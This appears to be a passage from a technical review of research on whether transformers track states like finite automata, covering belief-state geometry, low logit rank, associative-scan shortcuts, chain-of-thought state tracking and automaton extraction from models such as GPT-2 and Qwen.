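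If the parts are independent given the text so far, the belief can be described with far fewer numbers. Each part takes two, so five parts take ten. The probability of any joint state is then the product of the probabilities of the parts' states. For example, if the five parts are in their first states with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that all five are is about 0.15. In general, the joint belief takes one number fewer than the product of the parts' sizes, while the separate beliefs take the sum of the sizes minus the number of parts.

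Splitting the state into parts works only if new tokens don't make the parts dependent on each other. Mathematically, for every token x, the matrix Tₓ must be a tensor product of smaller matrices, one for each part. The belief about each part can then be updated separately, with no loss of information.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers use the short description. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch walks in parallel. A Bloch walk also has a three-number state, but no list of hidden states behind it. Each Mess3 process could produce three different outputs and each Bloch walk could produce four. Each of the 432 combinations had its own token, numbered from 0 to 431, so the token numbers themselves did not show that there were five parts.

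Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, compared with 11 after training. The theory predicted 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint belief. The main transformer had only 120 numbers at each position, too few for all 242 dimensions of the joint belief. But a transformer with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space doesn't explain the finding.

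To find where the transformer represented each part, they varied the outputs of one part, kept the other four fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations changed. These directions overlapped heavily before training, but afterwards the two main directions for each part were nearly at right angles to those for every other part. The separation was not exact, since the five parts needed 14 dimensions when counted separately but 12 together. The split was already visible in the embedding, the vector that stands for each token before the first layer.

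They then made the parts depend on each other. In one version, each part's behaviour depended on the outputs of the parts before it, much as the bracket automata depend on the depth counter. The separate beliefs are still exact in this case, and the transformer still learned them.

Random noise breaks the condition. Suppose some tokens are replaced at random, and one token suggests that the first part is in state 1 and the second is in state 3. If the first part really is in state 1, the token was probably genuine, which makes state 3 more likely for the second part. The beliefs about the two parts are now correlated, and storing them separately loses that information. At every noise level tested, the activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten with 20% noise, but with more noise they gradually spread into further dimensions,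 and the predictions improved.

This is encouraging for interpretation because it suggests that transformers split the state into separate parts by default, even when this makes their predictions worse. But the transformers were small, and the researchers knew the parts and could compute the correct beliefs, whereas both are unknown for ordinary text.

### Searching for belief states in language models

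*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, for the shapes that beliefs should produce. If a model tracks a belief about three hidden states, some of its activations should fill a triangle, or a tetrahedron if there are four states. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to write each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Levinson took 16,384 features from one layer, grouped those that lay in the same low-dimensional subspace, and fitted a triangle or tetrahedron to each group. Thirteen groups looked promising.

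A triangle can also appear without any beliefs. Suppose one feature is active in formal text, another in casual text and a third in instructions. Their activations might fit a triangle just because the three features divide the texts between them. The position inside the triangle would then add nothing to what the strongest feature already shows. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact and, to rule it out, tested whether the position predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group.

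Three of the 13 groups passed this test on texts near the corners, and four passed on texts in the interior. Two groups passed both, so five passed at least once. Levinson also made groups from random features. Three of these passed the same geometric screening, but none of the three passed either prediction test.

Passing the test shows that one feature is not enough, but it does not show a belief. The position might do better than any single feature only because it combines information from as many as 26 features. Levinson considers this possibility for the group with the strongest result, where the position explained 61% of the variation near the corners, compared with 54% for the best feature. However, Levinson could not find reliable names for that group's corners.

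Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards particular corners and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. Most of the real groups did no better than the random ones. The highest score, 0.419 out of 1, went to a group whose corners seemed to represent third-person, first-person and second-person text. It was the only group that both passed a prediction test and qualified for the steering test. But the judge could not recognise text from the second-person corner, and in the interior, where a genuine mixture should matter most, position predicted worse than a single feature. The search found a few shapes that could be beliefs, only one of which had a plausible interpretation.

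A more controlled approach is to add a hidden variable to the text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had the smaller Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while nudging its activations at every token in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction stayed the same for the next token with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

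An observer who knows the rule and Gemma's probabilities under each direction can compute the exact belief about which direction is active, and would guess that direction correctly 76% of the time. A linear probe on the new transformer guessed correctly 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, and explained about half of the variation in the exact belief (R² = 0.49). This shows that a transformer can track a hidden variable in varied text while also learning the language.

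Little of this performance depends on the transition rule, as a comparison with another transformer shows. The other transformer was trained on text in which the active direction jumped to any of the seven others instead of to a neighbour. On the ring documents, a probe on it was still right 52% of the time, with an R² of 0.41. It had learned to recognise the eight directions from recent words, but it could not have learned the ring from its training text. Only the small difference between the two transformers reflects learning which state follows which, and an extracted automaton is supposed to show exactly that. The ring did affect how the first transformer represented the eight states. Of the 2,520 possible ways to arrange them in a circle, the true order fitted its activations best.

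### Linear structure in a model's outputs

We can also look for a compact state without inspecting the model's internals. The method starts from a Hankel matrix, which is like the observation table in L* but covers every possible prefix and suffix. Each cell holds the weight or probability of the prefix followed by the suffix. The matrix's rank is the number of rows needed to produce all the others by scaling and adding. A DFA needs a state for each different row, but as *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) explains, the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton is exactly the rank.

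*Neural Network Based Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (2017) explains why. A weighted automaton with k states summarises every prefix as k numbers and every suffix as another k numbers. It fills in each cell of the Hankel matrix by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so the matrix has rank at most k. A researcher can also work in reverse and calculate an automaton's transition matrices from the Hankel matrix. HMMs are a special case of weighted automata, according to *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models* (2012). The three-state process in the earlier example therefore has a Hankel matrix of rank at most three, even though an observer can have infinitely many beliefs about it.

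Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, adapted this idea to language models by using logits, which are essentially the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. Their extended logit matrix has a row for each history h, meaning the text so far. It has a column for each pair of a future f, which is a possible continuation, and a token z that could come after it. The entry is

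L(h, (f, z)) = log P(z | hf) − average of log P(z′ | hf) over all tokens z′

where hf is the history followed by the future. If f is empty, the rank is low automatically, because a language model computes all its next-token logits from one vector of limited size. Nothing in the design guarantees a low rank for longer futures.

They prove that a model has an extended logit matrix of rank d at most, at every position, exactly when it is equivalent to an input-switched affine network (ISAN) with d numbers in its state. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, had introduced this kind of recurrent network to make language models easier to interpret. It has a separate matrix for each token, and reading a token multiplies the state by that token's matrix:

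x(t) = A(z(t)) x(t−1)

Another matrix turns the state into logits. In the theorem's version, all these matrices can also change with the position in the text.

To see why low rank leads to such a network, suppose that the row for any history h is a weighted sum of the rows for d fixed histories of the same length. The d weights can then serve as the state for h. Now add a token z to h. The new row is already part of the old one, in the columns whose futures begin with z, so the same weights still work if we add z to all d histories. A fixed matrix for each token then converts these weights into weights on the d histories chosen for the next position, which is the ISAN's update rule.

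Using logits allows a much smaller state than using probabilities. Suppose a text consists of 20 random bits followed by a slightly unreliable copy of them. An HMM would need a hidden state for each of the 2^20 (about a million) possible sequences. An ISAN needs only 21 numbers, one for each bit plus a constant used to set them, because the logits for each copied bit depend on just one of the stored bits. An HMM with N states can carry forward at most log₂ N bits, a limit the ISAN avoids.

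No real language model has exactly low rank, so what matters is how quickly the error falls as the rank increases. Golowich and colleagues computed part of the extended logit matrix for OLMo-7b, an open model with about seven billion parameters, using 10,000 histories and about as many futures from Wikipedia text. The matrix's i-th singular value, which measures how much the i-th dimension contributes, was roughly proportional to i^−0.536.

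The exponent matters because 0.5 is a threshold. If the values fall faster than i^−0.5, some fixed rank achieves a given relative error no matter how large the matrix is. If they fall more slowly, the rank has to grow in proportion to the matrix. The exponent hardly changed for smaller parts of the matrix, and most of the other models and texts tested also gave exponents slightly above 0.5. An untrained OLMo-1b gave 0.374, so the low rank comes from training.

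An exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold, though. If the pattern continued indefinitely, the relative error would fall as the rank to the power −0.036, and halving it would take about 200 million times the rank. Using a different measure, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, found that the average error in individual logits of OLMo2-1b fell faster, roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. The low rank of these models therefore does not mean that a small state gives accurate predictions.

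The two papers also prove that an algorithm can learn such a model efficiently by querying it, as L* does for DFAs. In a logit query, the algorithm submits a text and receives the logits for every possible next token. If the model has an exact rank of d, the number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with d, vocabulary size, text length and required accuracy. Learning from sample texts alone is probably intractable, even at rank two.

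The second paper extends the guarantee to models with approximately low rank, but assumes that the error falls as 1/d^C for some large constant C. Measurements on OLMo2-1b suggest a C of about 0.1, so the guarantee does not cover that model. In practice, a simplified version of the algorithm learned a model of rank 4,000 from a small network trained on children's stories. The learned model wrote mostly grammatical text, including the line "he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

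### Making a compact state readable

An ISAN's state is compact, but its update rule is large because it has a matrix for each token in place of a DFA's table. With 500 numbers in the state and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrices contain 500 × 500 × 100,000 = 25 billion numbers, even if the same matrices are used at every position. That is more than three times the number of parameters in OLMo-7b.

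The numbers in the state also have no fixed meaning. Rotating or stretching all the state vectors and changing the matrices to compensate gives a network with the same outputs. By contrast, a language's smallest DFA is unique except for the names of its states. Beliefs are easier to read than arbitrary vectors because the corners of the triangle provide natural coordinates. But using these coordinates requires finding the corners and working out what they represent, which Levinson rarely managed to do.

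Foerster and colleagues showed that choosing the right coordinates can make a state vector readable. They trained an ISAN with 35 numbers in its state to count open round and square brackets separately, up to five of each, and to report the counts one step late. They looked for coordinates in which most of the numbers were zero. In these coordinates, 12 numbers held the current counts, with a single 1 marking the count for each bracket type. The matrix for `[` moved the 1 for square brackets up a place and left the other where it was. Another 12 numbers held the previous counts for the delayed report, and the remaining 11 had no noticeable effect. This amounts to two six-state counters, a split automaton that a person can read. But the researchers used their knowledge of the task to choose the coordinates, and they left finding such coordinates automatically to future work.

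An ISAN's individual predictions can also be explained without naming its states, because every update is linear and the logits are therefore an exact sum of contributions from each earlier character. After "annual reve", the ISAN that Foerster and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text predicted "n", as in "revenue". Without the contribution of "annual", it would have predicted "r", as in "reverse". The ISAN matched an LSTM of the same size on this text, at about 1.6 bits per character, but on a larger collection it needed 1.36 bits, compared with 1.1 for the best LSTM.

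One can also group similar vectors to get back a list of states, as in the older extraction methods. Abdullah X tried this with the transformers trained on four-state HMMs, sorting their activations into four groups and counting how often one group followed another. The table compares the resulting transition probabilities with the true ones using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

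| How well symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Random states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

When the symbols revealed the state clearly, grouping recovered a good transition table, but it did almost as well without training. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case. When the symbols barely revealed the state, the recovered table was no better than one from random states, even though Abdullah X had supplied the correct number of groups. In that case, replacing an activation with the right group's average had almost the same effect on the output as using the wrong group's average. Yet these transformers predicted the next symbol as well as the others, within about 0.03 bits of the best possible. They could track the process well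 enough to predict it without having four distinct states to extract.

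## Does a transformer that behaves like an automaton compute like one?

A researcher who trains a transformer on a language with a known automaton can separately check whether extraction recovers the automaton and whether the transformer gets its answers by moving through the automaton's states. In small models, extraction often succeeds. But when researchers examined the transformers' internal computations, they found that the models usually reached the right state by a different method, unless they output each state as text along the way.

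### Extracting automata from small transformers

Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on seven simple languages of 0s and 1s. D1 and D2 consist of correctly nested brackets, at most one and two levels deep respectively. G2 and G3 record moves along a row of two or three squares, where a step past the end leaves the position unchanged. They trained each transformer to output the automaton's current state at each symbol, using strings of 32 symbols, and tested it on strings of 100.

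They then ran L* on each transformer, applying Weiss and colleagues' equivalence check to the activations just before the output step. The table gives averages over three transformers for each language, measured on the last ten symbols of the test strings.

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Automaton's agreement with transformer | Runs that recovered the exact target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
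| Ones (only 1s) | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| First (starts with 1) | 65% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| D1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| D2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| G2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| G3 | 95% | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Parity (odd number of 1s) | 46% | 50% | 2 of 3 |

Whenever a transformer had learned its language well, the extraction found the right automaton in 0.3 seconds or less. For G3, it found the exact target every time, even though the transformers got 5% of the predictions wrong. The automaton therefore left out the network's errors, as in the early work of Giles and colleagues.

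Parity is a more serious case. The transformers were correct only on strings shorter than those in training, and at the end of long strings they did no better than guessing. One of the three extractions ran out of time and returned a large automaton. The other two returned the correct two-state automaton in under a quarter of a second, even though the transformers had not learned the language. This is probably because the search for counterexamples starts with the shortest strings, on which the transformers were correct, and stops once it finds no more disagreements.

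Extraction also revealed problems that accuracy scores had hidden. Language models learn mostly from acceptable text, so Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on strings that belong to the language. On Ones, these transformers scored 0% at the end of the test strings. The extracted automaton matched their answers perfectly. It was the target automaton without its reject state, which left a single state that accepts every string. No string in Ones contains a 0, so the transformers never saw one in training and could fit the data without a reject state.

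A common scoring method could also give a perfect score to a model that had learned the G2 automaton instead of D1. The two automata have the same states, except that D1 also has a reject state. After an extra closing bracket, D1 rejects the string for good, while G2 ignores the bracket and stays in the same state. In many studies, the model predicts which symbols may come next, and a string counts as accepted if the model allows every symbol in it and allows it to end where it does. After the first forbidden symbol, the string counts as rejected whatever the model predicts, so the difference between D1 and G2 doesn't affect the score.

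### Extracting from an imitator

Zhang, Wei and Sun (*Automata Extraction from Transformers*, 2024) used a less direct method because they considered transformers to have no states. They trained BERT, a transformer often used to classify text, on each of 16 languages. They then trained a recurrent network to give the same answers as BERT and to end with a hidden vector close to the one from which BERT computes its answer. Finally, they ran L* on the recurrent network.

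For the eight languages that BERT had learned perfectly, the automata agreed with BERT on every string. For four languages that it had failed to learn, agreement was between 69% and 76%. The result for Parity is strange because the recurrent network agreed with BERT on only 50% of strings, yet the automaton extracted from that network agreed with BERT on 99.6%. The automaton therefore can't have described the network accurately. BERT classified about half of the strings correctly, so it may have given nearly the same answer to every string, which even an automaton with one state can match.

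Adriaensen and Maene object that the states of such an automaton correspond to regions of the recurrent network's activation space, not the transformer's. They also consider the recurrent network unnecessary, since L* works on the transformer directly. Zhang, Wei and Sun call the transitions a "simulation", because BERT has no transition from one symbol to the next. Matching the hidden vectors made the automata more accurate (on one language, agreement rose from 51% to 76%), but the recurrent network would have transitions whether or not BERT computes anything like them.

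They also found that the automata for poorly learned languages had around 30 states, when fewer than ten would usually be enough, and concluded that BERT memorises sequences. But L* tends to return large automata when a model's answers are noisy. For binary numbers divisible by three, the large automaton agreed with BERT on only 69% of strings, so many of its states may come from the extraction rather than from BERT.

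### Shortcuts to the final state

A DFA reads 100 symbols in 100 sequential steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of symbols, so it cannot use one layer for each step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies the alternatives, called shortcuts.

Liu and colleagues prove that for a large class of automata, called solvable automata, a transformer can compute the state with a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. The layers may need to be wider for longer inputs. The proof splits the automaton into counters that return to zero after reaching a fixed number and memory units that hold the last value written to them. Attention can find the value of either without going through the string in order. For Parity, attention can count all the 1s at once, and a later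 layer can check whether the total is odd.

Liu and colleagues found that the transformers they trained did learn shortcuts, but that these shortcuts often failed on inputs unlike the training data. A model that solves Parity by counting, for example, may fail when a string has more 1s than any string in training.

Some automata are not solvable. The standard example tracks five objects as someone rearranges them. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for inputs of every length, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. They prove that the same limit applies to Mamba and similar state-space models, which pass a state from each position to the next but update it by too simple a rule. A recurrent network can track the objects with one layer.

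For inputs up to a fixed length, transformers can also use an associative scan. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and go through four steps.

| Step | Instruction | Order afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Swap the first two | BAC |
| 2 | Swap the last two | BCA |
| 3 | Swap the first and last | ACB |
| 4 | Move the first to the end | CBA |

An automaton with six states, one for each order, would go through the last column from top to bottom. An associative scan combines the instructions instead. In the first layer, position 2 combines steps 1 and 2, which together move the first object to the end. At the same time, position 4 combines steps 3 and 4, which together swap the first two objects. In the second layer, position 4 reads the result from position 2 and combines it with its own. Moving the first object to the end and then swapping the first two turns ABC into BCA and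 then CBA, the right answer.

This works because rearrangements are associative, meaning we can group neighbouring steps in any way as long as we keep them in order. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. The intermediate results are instructions that would apply to any starting order, not states of the automaton. Position 3 computes the order ACB for its own output, but position 4 never uses it.

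A model can also narrow down the answer first by using parity, which is whether a rearrangement amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps. Steps 1, 2 and 3 are each one swap and step 4 amounts to two, so the total is five, which is odd. Only three of the six orders (BAC, ACB and CBA) are an odd number of swaps away from ABC, so the model can rule out the other three. Finding the parity takes only a few layers, because the model only has to count the steps with odd parity. An associative scan can then choose among the remaining orders.

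### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined which of these methods models use after training. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, for three objects and for five, and trained language models to give the objects' order after each rearrangement. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer open model already trained on ordinary text.

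Their main test was a form of activation patching. They took two sequences that differed only in the first step and ran the model on the second. At one layer, they replaced the activations at every position up to a chosen point with those from the first sequence. If the model's final answer then changed to that of the first sequence, information about the first step must still have been somewhere in those positions at that layer.

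In an associative scan, this information moves towards the end of the sequence in jumps that double in length with each layer, so the replaced part has to become exponentially longer in deeper layers, whereas in a step-by-step simulation it would have to grow by only one position per layer. All the models that learned the task showed the exponential pattern. In some of them, the replacement only partly worked in a middle region, where the model gave an order with the wrong parity. These models had already worked out the parity in the early layers and moved it to the final position, where the replacement did not reach it. The region disappeared when the two sequences had the same parity.

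Other tests separated the models into the same two groups.

| Test | Associative scan only | Parity first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe for parity | Fails until the last layer, and sometimes there too | Succeeds in early layers |
| Attention in early layers | No heads that favour odd steps | Some heads attend almost only to odd steps |
| Progress during training | Parity and exact order improve together | Parity improves first |
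| Sequences longer than in training | Parity and order fail at the same length | Parity stays correct for longer |

Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Pythia-160M has only 12 layers, so it could not have followed 100 steps at one layer per step. They also caution that their tests are "necessary, but not sufficient" for either mechanism. The details did not fit the theory neatly. The attention patterns looked like several overlapping trees, and the part of the parity-first mechanism that chooses among the remaining orders seemed fragile and may rely partly on memorisation.

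In the parity-first models for three objects, the activations for the six orders formed a triangular prism. One direction represented parity, and the perpendicular plane represented which of three pairs the order belonged to. These models thus split a six-state automaton into a two-state part and a three-state part, much as Shai and colleagues' transformers separated independent processes. Different models paired the orders differently, so the task alone did not determine the split.

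Which mechanism a model learned depended partly on chance, and changing only the order of the training data could switch it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms. Pythia models usually learned the associative scan if they had first been trained on text, and the parity-first mechanism otherwise. Training any of these models on parity alone beforehand led them to learn the parity-first mechanism.

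If L* tested only sequences that both kinds of model get right, it would return the same six-state automaton for both in the three-object case. But the associative-scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the other kind, so the automaton would not show a difference that affects how far a user can rely on the model.

### Writing the state down

A transformer can avoid these limits by producing a chain of thought, which is text it writes while working towards an answer. If it writes down the state after each step, it can read that state back as part of its input. It then only has to combine the last written state with the next instruction, as a DFA's transition function does. The text serves the same purpose as the hidden vector in a recurrent network. Liu and colleagues had already found that guiding models towards solutions of this kind made them less brittle.

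To look for an automaton inside such a model, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on three tasks, each with 60 states and 60 possible instructions. The easiest task was addition modulo 60, and the hardest was applying even permutations to five objects. The transformer's input was the full list of instructions, followed by the states it had written so far. With chain of thought, the transformers solved all three tasks at lengths where transformers without it failed. They also succeeded when training sequences used only some of the instructions and test sequences mixed all of them. A recurrent network failed this test.

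Activation patching showed that the feed-forward networks of the last few layers mostly determine the next state. Of the 3,600 combinations of state and instruction, exactly 60 lead to any given state. For each neuron, the researchers found the 60 combinations for which it contributed most to the output and compared them with the 60 that lead to each state. They could assign 90% of the neurons in the final layer to a state, using a lenient threshold that required only 12 of the 60 combinations to match. About 15% of the neurons matched a state perfectly.

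They then measured the overlap between the neurons active on two prompts, dividing the number active on both by the number active on either. They called this overlap "compression" when the prompts lead to the same state, and one minus the overlap "distinction" when the prompts lead to different states. Both averaged close to 1 at every step, and a larger model and the other tasks gave similar results. (Vafa and colleagues' tests of world models use the same names for different measures.)

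These figures are less impressive than they sound. Each state has its own token, which the last layers have to select, so any accurate model is likely to have similar activity there for prompts with the same answer. The comparisons also covered only prompts at the same step. Across steps, the most active neurons included on average only about a quarter of those assigned to the correct state, so the model used partly different neurons for the same state at different steps.

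Changing the written states gives better evidence, because a DFA's next state depends only on its current state and the next symbol. When the researchers replaced earlier written states with wrong ones but left the last one unchanged, the model still predicted the next state almost perfectly. When they replaced the last one, accuracy fell to 1.7%. In all three tasks, applying the same instruction to two different states always gives different results, so a model that follows the transition table from a wrong state must get the next state wrong.

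They could also train the model out of this behaviour using examples in which the last written state was wrong. It then predicted the correct next state 89.6% of the time. It appeared to recover the true state by attending to its own activations at the previous step. The retrained model would look more accurate from outside, but its written text would no longer be a complete record of its state.

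Another version of the model was trained on examples that left out some of the written states. A probe at a single position could then read the next state and the two after it, with later states appearing in deeper layers. Suppressing the first of these states made the second almost impossible to read. So over a few steps, this model did seem to go through the states in order, in successive layers.

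The learned procedure became unreliable on sequences longer than those in training. Models trained on sequences of up to 20 instructions got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 53% at length 23 and none at length 30, while a recurrent network made no errors. The transition table is the same at every length, but the model also has to find the right instruction among all those in the prompt, and it is not clear whether it fails at finding the instruction or at applying the table.

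In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model needs to be shown the state. They turned the rearrangement of five objects into Python sessions in which commands swap variables and print statements reveal some of their values. Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, learned to follow swaps when prints were frequent, but its accuracy fell quickly as prints became rarer. When the commands made arbitrary rearrangements instead of swaps, it failed as soon as prints were less frequent than commands.

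They compared this with DeltaNet, a recurrent network with a simple linear update. When they allowed the update to reverse a direction in the state vector, which a swap requires, DeltaNet learned the task and kept working on sequences longer than those in training. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, did not. They traced DeltaNet's ability to a single head in layer 12. Restricting that head's updates ruined DeltaNet's accuracy, while restricting any other head in the layer made no difference. A researcher extracting an automaton from this network would therefore know which vector to examine.

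### Pretrained models on known processes

The experiments described so far used models trained on the task itself. Other researchers have prompted existing language models with output from a known finite-state process and examined how the models continue it.

In *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Raman and colleagues (2025) described a path through a random DFA in words, such as "Take action M, go to state b", and asked models for the state after the last action. The models had between 8 million and 1.5 billion parameters, all much smaller than current ones. Accuracy was often perfect with few states and many transitions in the prompt, but fell as the number of states grew. Larger models were usually more accurate.

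To apply a transition rule, a model has to combine the current state with the action. The researchers used activation patching and found no sign that information about both reached the final position, even in the largest models. They concluded that the models were mostly matching patterns in the prompt, through several attention heads that interact only weakly. This can work well without tracking the state, for example when action M has led to state b every time so far and the model can answer "b" again.

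Hidden Markov models (HMMs) are a harder test because the state never appears in the text. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave open models from the Qwen and Llama families sequences of up to 2,048 symbols from 234 different HMMs. Without further training, the models' predictions often came close to the best possible, as calculated from the true probabilities. They did less well when the sequences were very random or the hidden state changed slowly.

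One possible explanation is that the models keep a belief state and update it after every symbol. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested this against other possibilities. They first compared the predictions of 12 models with those of several known algorithms on 75 HMMs with four hidden states. No single algorithm matched the models in every setting.

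They then used probes and interventions to test which algorithm Qwen3-1.7B uses. One candidate was a bigram rule, which looks only at the last symbol. Another was a "soft n-gram", which adds up a contribution from each of the last few symbols, using weights learned from the prompt. A third, the spectral method, updates a vector much like a belief after every symbol. For each algorithm, a probe read the quantity that the algorithm would compute, and an intervention changed that quantity to its value for a different sequence. If the model uses the quantity, its prediction should change to match.

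When the last symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, interventions on all three worked. When symbols were noisy and the hidden state changed slowly, a good prediction had to draw on many symbols. Changing the bigram quantity then had almost no effect, even though a probe could read it easily, and changing the soft n-gram had a clearly stronger effect than changing the spectral quantity. The model's outputs also favored the soft n-gram, since they had converged to its predictions by the 64th symbol. Changing the exact belief shifted the predictions too, as expected, since it contains much of the same information as the soft n-gram. Dai and colleagues concluded that the models approximate the best prediction from a limited window of recent symbols and do not carry out the full belief update.

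Such an approximation can be very accurate when the hidden state changes quickly, because older symbols then add little to the prediction. But it leads to a different automaton: with four symbols and a window of four, a predictor with fixed weights could need up to 4^4 = 256 states, one for each possible window, although the process has only four hidden states. Dai and colleagues found the same kind of computation in a one-layer transformer they trained on a single three-state HMM. Its output weights were almost the same as those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols.

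The interventions also showed that activations can contain a belief without the model using it. In the early layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a probe read the belief accurately, but replacing the entire activation vector there did not produce the expected change in the prediction when the symbols were noisy and the state changed slowly. Later layers could probably collect the same information again from earlier positions. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted less well, a probe also read the belief accurately, but no intervention moved the output towards the prediction the belief implied.

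### Predicting outputs and predicting interventions

If an extracted automaton matches a model on every string tested, it is reasonable to use the automaton to predict the model's outputs on similar strings of about the same length. These predictions can quickly fail on longer strings, as they do for parity. As in the quotation example, the match does not justify predicting what will happen if someone changes the model's activations.

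In the four-step example, suppose a researcher changes the order recorded after step 3 from ACB to BAC. In the automaton, step 4 then moves the first object to the end, which gives ACB. A model that writes down its states should also answer ACB if the researcher makes the change in the text. A model that uses an associative scan should still answer CBA, because position 4 does not use the order computed at position 3.

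An extracted automaton can still help researchers find the mechanism. Li, Guo and Andreas knew the task's states in advance, so they could train probes for the order and choose pairs of sequences with the same or opposite parity. When the task is less well understood, extraction could provide the list of states to look for. It could also provide pairs of inputs that end in different states, which activation patching requires.

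## What have automata built from language models' hidden states and outputs shown?

Researchers can check an automaton extracted for bracket matching or parity against the correct one. Nobody knows the correct automaton for how a language model reasons or when it tells the truth, so we need other tests. A useful automaton should predict something that a simpler tool, such as a classifier trained on the same activations, would miss. Its states should also reflect structure in the model rather than the settings of the extraction method, because a clustering algorithm set to find five groups will return five groups from almost any data.

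### Probabilistic automata from constrained outputs

L* needs a short list of symbols and a behaviour with few states, and GPT-2 has neither when it writes freely. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, therefore restricted GPT-2's output and learned an automaton for the restricted model. They used a guide, a small hand-written automaton that lists the symbols allowed at each step, and set the probability of every other symbol to zero. They could also keep only the most likely remaining symbols, such as the top two, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

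The learned machine is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton. Each state has a probability for every next symbol and for ending the text, and each symbol leads to exactly one next state. Building it requires a rule for when two sets of probabilities count as the same. For example, if the rule allows a difference of up to 0.15, then 0.4 counts as the same as 0.5, and 0.5 as the same as 0.6, but 0.4 and 0.6 count as different. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, explain that a rule like this doesn't determine a unique set of states, so the automaton depends on arbitrary grouping choices.

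Their alternative divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treats two sets of probabilities as the same if each symbol's probability falls in the same interval in both. Two prefixes share a state if their probabilities count as the same after every continuation, as in the Myhill–Nerode definition. This gives one definite set of states, although nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.499 and 0.501, may fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

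Small differences in probability can still greatly change the number of states needed. In one of their examples, a model continues a string of `a`s with probability 0.5 at every step. A second model continues with probability 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the length of the string so far. The first model needs one state, but the second needs infinitely many if the lengths that give 0.4 are spaced further and further apart.

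When a guide constrains GPT-2's output by ruling out a symbol, the model's predictions after that symbol no longer matter, but the ordinary definition of a state still compares them. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues changed the definition so that two possible prefixes share a state if the model gives the same probabilities after every continuation that is possible for both. For example, two prefixes might lead to the same predictions as long as only `a` follows, but to different ones after `b`. They now share a state if `b` has probability zero after both. All impossible prefixes form a single, separate class.

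This relation is a congruence, meaning that adding the same symbol to two equivalent prefixes gives two equivalent prefixes. Each state therefore has a single next state for each symbol. The new definition also lets the learner make fewer queries by skipping impossible strings. On random automata with about 1,000 states, the algorithm ran roughly 24 times as fast as a standard one.

Another difficulty is that the guide's symbols may be whole words, but GPT-2 reads tokens, and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can split a word into several. For example, "medicine" is one token with a space in front and three ("med", "ic" and "ine") without. The researchers multiplied the probabilities of a word's tokens to get the word's probability. They then limited GPT-2 to ten fields, kept the top two, and compared how it continued "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained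 in".

| Prompt | Words with a space in front | Words without a space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Engineering appears only for the man in one setting and only for the woman in the other, so a study of gender bias could reach opposite conclusions depending on the tokenizer. The version without spaces probably tests run-together text such as "inmedicine", which GPT-2 would rarely have seen in training. The automaton also adds little here, since running GPT-2 on the two prompts would give the same numbers.

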